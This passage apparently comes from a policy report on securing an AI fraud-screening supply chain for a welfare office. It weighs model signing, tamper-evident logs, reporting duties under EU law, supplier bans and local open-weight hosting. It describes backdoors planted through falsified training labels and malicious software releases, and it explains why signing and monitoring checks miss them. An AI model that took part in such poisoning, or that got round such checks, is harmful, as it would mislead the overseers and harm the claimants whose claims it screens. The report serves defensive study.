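A record that follows the guidance would reveal much less about the hosted model. Anyone without access to a model's file must record its hash as unknown, so the integrator would have to write "unknown" for the model in B, which can change without notice. The guidance also has no entry for a system's written instructions or its decision threshold. An integrator could lower the fraud threshold from 0.5 to 0.09, and every entry except the date of the last update could stay the same. The group considered but left out an entry for how autonomously a system acts, which would help in judging the damage from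 a compromise.

All this is voluntary, and the group says an inventory is not enough without tools such as vulnerability scanners. In July, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partners in other countries published *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which covers software in general and is also voluntary. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require an inventory in a product's technical documentation from December 2027. Manufacturers will have to show it to the authorities on request but won't have to give it to customers, so the office needs to ask for it in its contract.

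### What a signature proves

Signing lets a user check where a file came from. The check works like this:

1. The maker computes a hash of each file in the model or package.
2. The maker combines the hashes with a private key, a secret number, to produce a signature, and publishes it with the files.
3. The user downloads the files and computes the hashes again.
4. The user applies the maker's public key, which anyone may know, to the signature and compares the result with the new hashes.

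RSA, an older signing method, shows why this works. Suppose the private key is 7, the public key is 3, and every result is reduced to its remainder after division by 33. If the hash is 4, the signature is 4^7 = 16,384, which leaves 16. The user computes 16^3 = 4,096, which leaves 4, the same as the hash. If someone alters the file so that its hash becomes 5, the signature still gives 4, so the check fails. Real keys have hundreds of digits, because anyone could work out a private key as small as 7.

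A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed exactly these files, but the user still needs to know whose key it is. Sigstore, a free signing service, ties each signature to an account, such as an email address or a company's release system. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* gives commands for checking a model, and the user enters the expected identity in them. This check would expose a copy published under a lookalike name, as Mithril Security's was, as long as the user enters the real developer's identity.

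Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) overstates the check by saying it confirms that a model is "exactly what was intended by its creators". If someone in D falsified 250 labels, the integrator would unknowingly train the backdoor into the model and then sign it, and the file would pass every later check.

The two attacks on LiteLLM show that verifying where software came from doesn't ensure it is safe. A user who required the official release system's signature would have rejected the March versions but accepted the October one.

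Signing also doesn't help customers of a hosted model, because they receive only its answers, not the model file. It is mainly useful for downloaded models. OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, notes that the team that trains a base model is usually not the team that deploys it.

Tools for signing models are ready, but no general law requires anyone to use them. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a free program that signs models of any format or size. HiddenLayer, a security company that helps lead the project, says NVIDIA is already adopting the standard for its model catalogue.

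### Logs that the office keeps

The office can keep its own record of how the system behaves, which is useful even if a supplier hides a change. For each claim, the log should contain the text sent to the model, the instructions, the model's name and version, the score, the threshold and the officer's decision. The integrator would have to give the office any of these details that it cannot see itself.

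The log is cheap to store. An office that sends 500 claims a day, at about 5,500 tokens each and four characters a token, produces 11 million characters a day, or under three gigabytes a year. Protecting the log is harder. If it sits in the same account as the screening software, the cloud company in C removes both when it closes the account, and an intruder who alters scores there can alter the log too.

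Hashes can also help protect the log. Each entry can include the hash of the previous one, so anyone who changes an old entry must recompute every later entry. If the office sends the latest hash to an outside body such as an ombudsman every evening, even an intruder who rewrites the whole log cannot make it match the hashes already sent.

A log does not prevent interference, but it can reveal all three kinds afterwards. It shows when scores shifted, which instructions were in use and which claims someone should reopen. It will not reveal a backdoor that affects one claim in ten thousand unless someone already suspects the employer involved. Keeping a log also means storing sensitive data about claimants for longer, so more of it could be stolen.

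The EU AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. This minimum is probably too short, because an appeal or the discovery of a fault may take longer. The duty begins with the other high-risk duties on 2 December 2027, but offices can start keeping logs now.

### Duties to report

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to manufacturers of "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software sold in the EU. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, more than a year before the rest of its product rules (NCSC Ireland, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). A manufacturer must report any vulnerability in its product that attackers are exploiting, and any severe incident that affects the product's security. According to TechTarget, severe incidents include the introduction of malicious code, while routine bugs and flaws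 that the manufacturer fixes before anyone exploits them do not count.

According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, a manufacturer that learns an intruder has planted code in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72 hours. It must submit a final report within a month, or, for an exploited vulnerability, within 14 days of a fix becoming available. It must also inform affected users.

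The reporting period starts when the manufacturer becomes aware of the problem. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* adds that a customer's complaint or a news report can start it, but that manufacturers need not search their old products for problems. A company that monitors its product poorly may therefore have less to report.

The duty covers only part of the welfare office's chain, even if A belongs to the EU. The integrator is a manufacturer if it sells its product as software. The company in B probably isn't, because the Act largely leaves out services that customers reach only online. The firm in D isn't one either, because it sells no product with digital elements. The *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026), from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, says that open-source "stewards" must report to the extent that they take part in a product's development. Stewards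 are organisations that support open-source projects, so a lone volunteer in E would not be one.

An early warning may also come too late. The malicious LiteLLM release of October was online for about two hours, so even a punctual warning could have arrived after the attack was over. It would still let other customers know to change their passwords. The duty also covers only a maker's own products, so an Australian copy of the Act would not have made OpenAI report the breach of the Medicare portal, which belonged to someone else.

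AI laws add a different kind of report. Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system will have at most 15 days to report a serious incident. Serious incidents include breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights, so a provider would probably have to report a system that refused claimants because of their ethnicity, but might not have to report one that refused them because it misread a digit. This duty will take practical effect in December 2027. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents to the AI Office since August 2025, and New York's RAISE Act will add a reporting duty for developers of leading models.

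None of these duties would require the company in B to report deliberately retuning its model, because a lawful business decision is not an attack and is usually not an incident. Authorised representatives do not solve this problem, since a company like Clearview can decline to appoint one.

### Banning foreign components

A government can also ban components from certain countries. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department adopted a rule against importing or selling passenger cars with certain connectivity or automated-driving technology from China or Russia. As adopted, it applies to software starting with model year 2027 and to hardware starting with model year 2030. Chander (2026), in *The National Security Internet*, says the rule effectively bars the sale of Chinese cars in the United States.

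The department was concerned that a foreign government could use a car to track people or listen to them, or could make the car crash. Ruter's test of the Chinese bus in Oslo gives this concern some support. American officials similarly fear that Beijing could use Chinese cranes to cripple ports during a conflict.

The EU is still debating a broader measure, a revised Cybersecurity Act that the Commission proposed in January 2026 to deal with "strategic risks of undue foreign interference and critical dependencies", as quoted in TechInformed's *EU Cybersecurity Act revamp aims to phase out high risk suppliers*. Under the proposal, the Commission could designate whole countries as a cybersecurity concern and classify suppliers under their control as high-risk. Jones Day's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States Concerns Over EU Competence* (2026) explains that these suppliers would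 be automatically excluded from public procurement and EU funding, and that customers might be ordered to remove equipment they had bought lawfully. If the Commission classified the company in B as high-risk, the welfare office could no longer buy its model.

The Council of the European Union's *Progress report* (2026), dated 22 May, records governments' formal reservations about how the EU would identify high-risk suppliers, and several governments asked the Council's lawyers whether the proposal had the right legal basis. TechCentral.ie's *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China*, citing Politico, reports that governments have now dropped country designations for fear of Chinese retaliation. The draft would still allow the EU to exclude individual suppliers, but Parliament and the governments must agree on a text before it becomes law.

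Chander argues that such bans are expensive and easy to get around. He is a law professor at Georgetown University and led briefs supporting TikTok's challenge to the American law that required its sale or ban. He points out that spies can hack, recruit an employee or buy data from a broker without owning a supplier. His examples include a Twitter employee convicted of spying for Saudi Arabia and location data from a Florida broker that let reporters follow soldiers at an American base in Germany.

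He also lists the costs of bans. Congress has approved nearly $5 billion to replace Huawei and ZTE equipment in American networks. Restrictions on foreign drones left two federal land agencies without enough drones for wildfire work, so they used helicopters, which can cost more and put crews at greater risk. Bans also invite retaliation and reduce competition. Taken to their logical end, they would require officials to vet every supplier's staff, shareholders and own suppliers.

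Most of this argument concerns stolen data. A thief needs only one copy of the claim files and has many ways to get it. Someone who wants to stop the office's screening on a chosen day has fewer options, and a government that can give orders to the supplier doesn't need to hack anything, as the suspension of Fable 5 showed. Chander's best example of altered software is SolarWinds, a Texas company whose network-monitoring product Russian intelligence infiltrated from 2019. Infected updates with the company's valid signature carried malicious code into the US Defense Department, Homeland Security and the Treasury. A ban on Russian software would not have stopped the attack, because the supplier was American.

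The disagreement can be put as a comparison. Let c be the yearly chance that a foreign government uses its power over the supplier, h the chance that intruders compromise that supplier, and d the chance that they compromise the domestic replacement. For small probabilities, a ban lowers the total risk if

d < h + c.

If a foreign supplier carries a 1% risk of an ordinary break-in (h) and a 0.5% risk of an attack ordered by its government (c), switching to a domestic supplier makes an office safer only if that supplier's risk is below 1.5%. A small local firm with a 3% risk would make the office less safe. But a government's order could hit every office in the country at once, perhaps during a war. If such an attack does ten times the harm of an ordinary break-in, c counts ten times and the limit rises to 6%, so the local firm becomes the better choice. Nobody can measure c well, which is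 probably why people with the same facts disagree about banning foreign suppliers.

A narrower ban could target control instead of nationality. European telecoms, car, cloud and electricity associations proposed this in a joint letter, which InfoCom's *Κλαδικοί φορείς ζητούν αξιολόγηση κινδύνου πριν από αποκλεισμούς προμηθευτών* (2026) summarises. They would restrict a component because of who supplied it only if the supplier could still access, update or influence it after installation. Ford made a similar suggestion about cars. The associations have an interest in a narrow rule because their members would bear the cost of replacing equipment. The proposal is still a sensible way to prevent shutdowns. It would cover the hosted model in B but not a model file on the office's own machine, so it would miss a backdoor that someone planted in the file before the download, which needs no further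 access.

### Hosting at home and open-weight models

France requires cloud companies that serve government agencies and vital services to be immune from non-EU law. Local servers alone do not meet this standard. Bruno Le Maire, then finance minister, said Google and Microsoft could take part by licensing their technology to French companies.

If the office moved from the cloud company in C to a local one that meets this standard, C's courts could no longer order anyone to lock its account or hand over its files. The United States could still forbid the licensor from supplying updates to the French operator. The service would keep running, but unpatched security holes would accumulate. Chander notes that a protected local provider may have weaker security than a global one.

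Moving the machines from C to A does not change the software, so a backdoor in a library would remain. If the screening product continues to call the hosted model in B, the office is also still exposed to changes made by the company hosting it and to B's government.

Running an open-weight model on local machines protects an office against a shutdown by the supplier and against later edits to the model's goal or logic. The office can compute the model file's hash every night to confirm that it has not changed.

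An office that runs its own copy of a model in A would keep whatever the model already contained. According to international guidance on AI supply chains, cited in TechInformed's *CISA, G7 partners outline minimum AI SBOM elements*, pre-trained models and datasets from third parties bring risks of their own. DeepSeek-R1's weaker code for Tibet and its refusals over Falun Gong came from the weights, so any copy in A would behave the same way. The office would also lose the supplier's filters, which partly explain why closed American models resisted hijacking better in CAISI's tests.

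An office that rejected every foreign model might have few models left to use. According to the industry letter, barring open models by country of origin could leave Europe dependent on a few proprietary models from outside the EU. An office would then avoid the risk of a backdoor in a file it could scan, but would have to use a hosted model it could neither scan nor keep.

### Agreements between states

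If country A wants records from B, C or D, it needs those countries' help. International agreements on AI are weak in this respect.

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI opened for signature in September 2024. This treaty binds only the states that ratify it, and in 2025 it did not yet have the five ratifications it needs to take effect. Parties must ensure that their use of AI respects human rights, and that people significantly affected by a decision can get enough information to challenge it. They may choose how to regulate private companies and need not apply the treaty to national security. The treaty would strengthen a claimant's position against the office in A, but it gives A no power over a company in B.

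The international network of AI safety and security institutes, which began in 2024, lets government testers compare methods and run joint tests. Membership creates no legal duties. An institute generally sees an unreleased model because the company allows it to, and it cannot order a foreign company to hand over logs.

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported after the meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi. The channel could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. The two countries also announced a dialogue, but no treaty, and a welfare office in a third country has no access to the channel or the dialogue.

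Older criminal-law agreements have more force.

| Arrangement | Binding | Can it compel evidence across a border? |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe AI convention | On states that ratify it, once in effect | No |
| Network of AI institutes | No | No |
| US–China incident channel | Not as announced | No |
| Budapest Convention on Cybercrime (2001) | Yes | Members must help one another's police preserve and obtain data, with some grounds for refusal |
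| EU electronic-evidence regulation | Yes, since 18 August 2026 | Yes, in criminal cases, from many online services that operate in the EU |

Under the EU regulation, a prosecutor or judge in one member state can send an order directly to an online service's establishment or representative in another. The service normally has ten days to respond, or eight hours in an emergency. If A belongs to the EU and the cloud company in C has European customers, A's police may no longer need C's help to get the company's records. But an order requires a suspected crime, and if the company in B changed its own model within the law, A would have no offence to investigate.

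### The measures compared

| Measure | Goal change | Altered logic | Shutdown | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component inventory | Misses edited instructions and thresholds | Shows who has a known bad component | Shows shared dependence | Voluntary; EU duty from December 2027 |
| Signing | Stops swapped files only | Stops swapped files, passes poisoned training | No effect | Voluntary |
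| Deployer's logs and reruns | Reveal it | Reveal common changes, miss rare triggers | Preserve records if kept elsewhere | Voluntary; EU duty to keep logs from December 2027 |
| Cyber Resilience Act reports | Reveal known attacks on products | Reveal known attacks on products | Reveal known attacks on products | In force since 11 September 2026 |
| AI Act incident reports | Reveal some serious harm | Reveal some serious harm | Reveal it if it does serious harm | Partly in force; high-risk duties from December 2027 |
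| Bans on foreign components | Stop orders from that government, not intruders | Stop orders from that government, not intruders | Stop that government's orders | In force for cars in the US; EU draft |
| Hosting at home | Little effect | Little effect | Stops orders to a foreign host | Required for some French services |
| Own copy of an open-weight model | Stops the supplier's later edits | Stops later edits, keeps existing backdoors | Stops withdrawal of the model | Available now |
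| Criminal-evidence agreements | Help to trace criminals afterwards | Help to trace criminals afterwards | Help to trace criminals afterwards | In force between members |

### What the welfare office could do first

The office cannot change B's law or make the firm in D keep records, but it can start with three measures that need no foreign cooperation.

The office should first keep its own log, rerun a fixed set of 300 settled claims every night and count flags by town. By the 3/q rule, if a change affects 1% of claims, a set of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one affected claim. The counts catch narrower changes. If one town sends 10 honest claims a day and the model starts flagging 20% of them instead of 3%, the office would see about 20 flags from that town in ten working days instead of 3. Neither check is likely to reveal a change that affects one claim in ten thousand,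 because it would touch one of the office's claims only about every 20 working days.

Next, it should add a rule for new components to its contract with the integrator. The integrator would keep an inventory, check signatures where they exist and install no ordinary release less than a week old. PyPI removed the malicious LiteLLM versions within about three hours in both attacks, so a week's wait would have avoided them. It would not have stopped the xz backdoor, which went unnoticed for about five weeks. An urgent fix for a weakness that attackers are already using should skip the wait, and reports under the Cyber Resilience Act will help the integrator recognise such cases. The wait also relies on other users installing releases first and noticing problems.

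The third protection is a fallback. The office keeps an open-weight model on its own machines, tested on settled claims, and decides in advance to keep paying claimants when there are no scores. This protects claimants from a shutdown, whether an attacker, a supplier or a government causes it.

Even with these measures, the company in B can retune its model slightly, and the office may not notice if only a few claims near the threshold change. The cloud company in C still holds the claim files, and C's courts can order it to hand them over. Refused claimants still have no practical way to recover losses from anyone outside A.

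The labels from D are the most serious weakness, because both the hosted model and the fallback learn from them. Rechecking all 100,000 at three minutes each would take 5,000 hours, or about three years of one officer's work. The office could instead ask the integrator to have a firm in another country label the same claims separately. If both firms get 3% wrong at random, they will disagree on about 5,800 claims. If someone in D has falsified 250 labels to favour one employer, most of them will be among the disagreements, and an officer who sorts these by employer should notice them. An attacker would then have to bribe people at both firms. If both firms follow the same written guidance, the second set of labels would not reveal a mistake in it.
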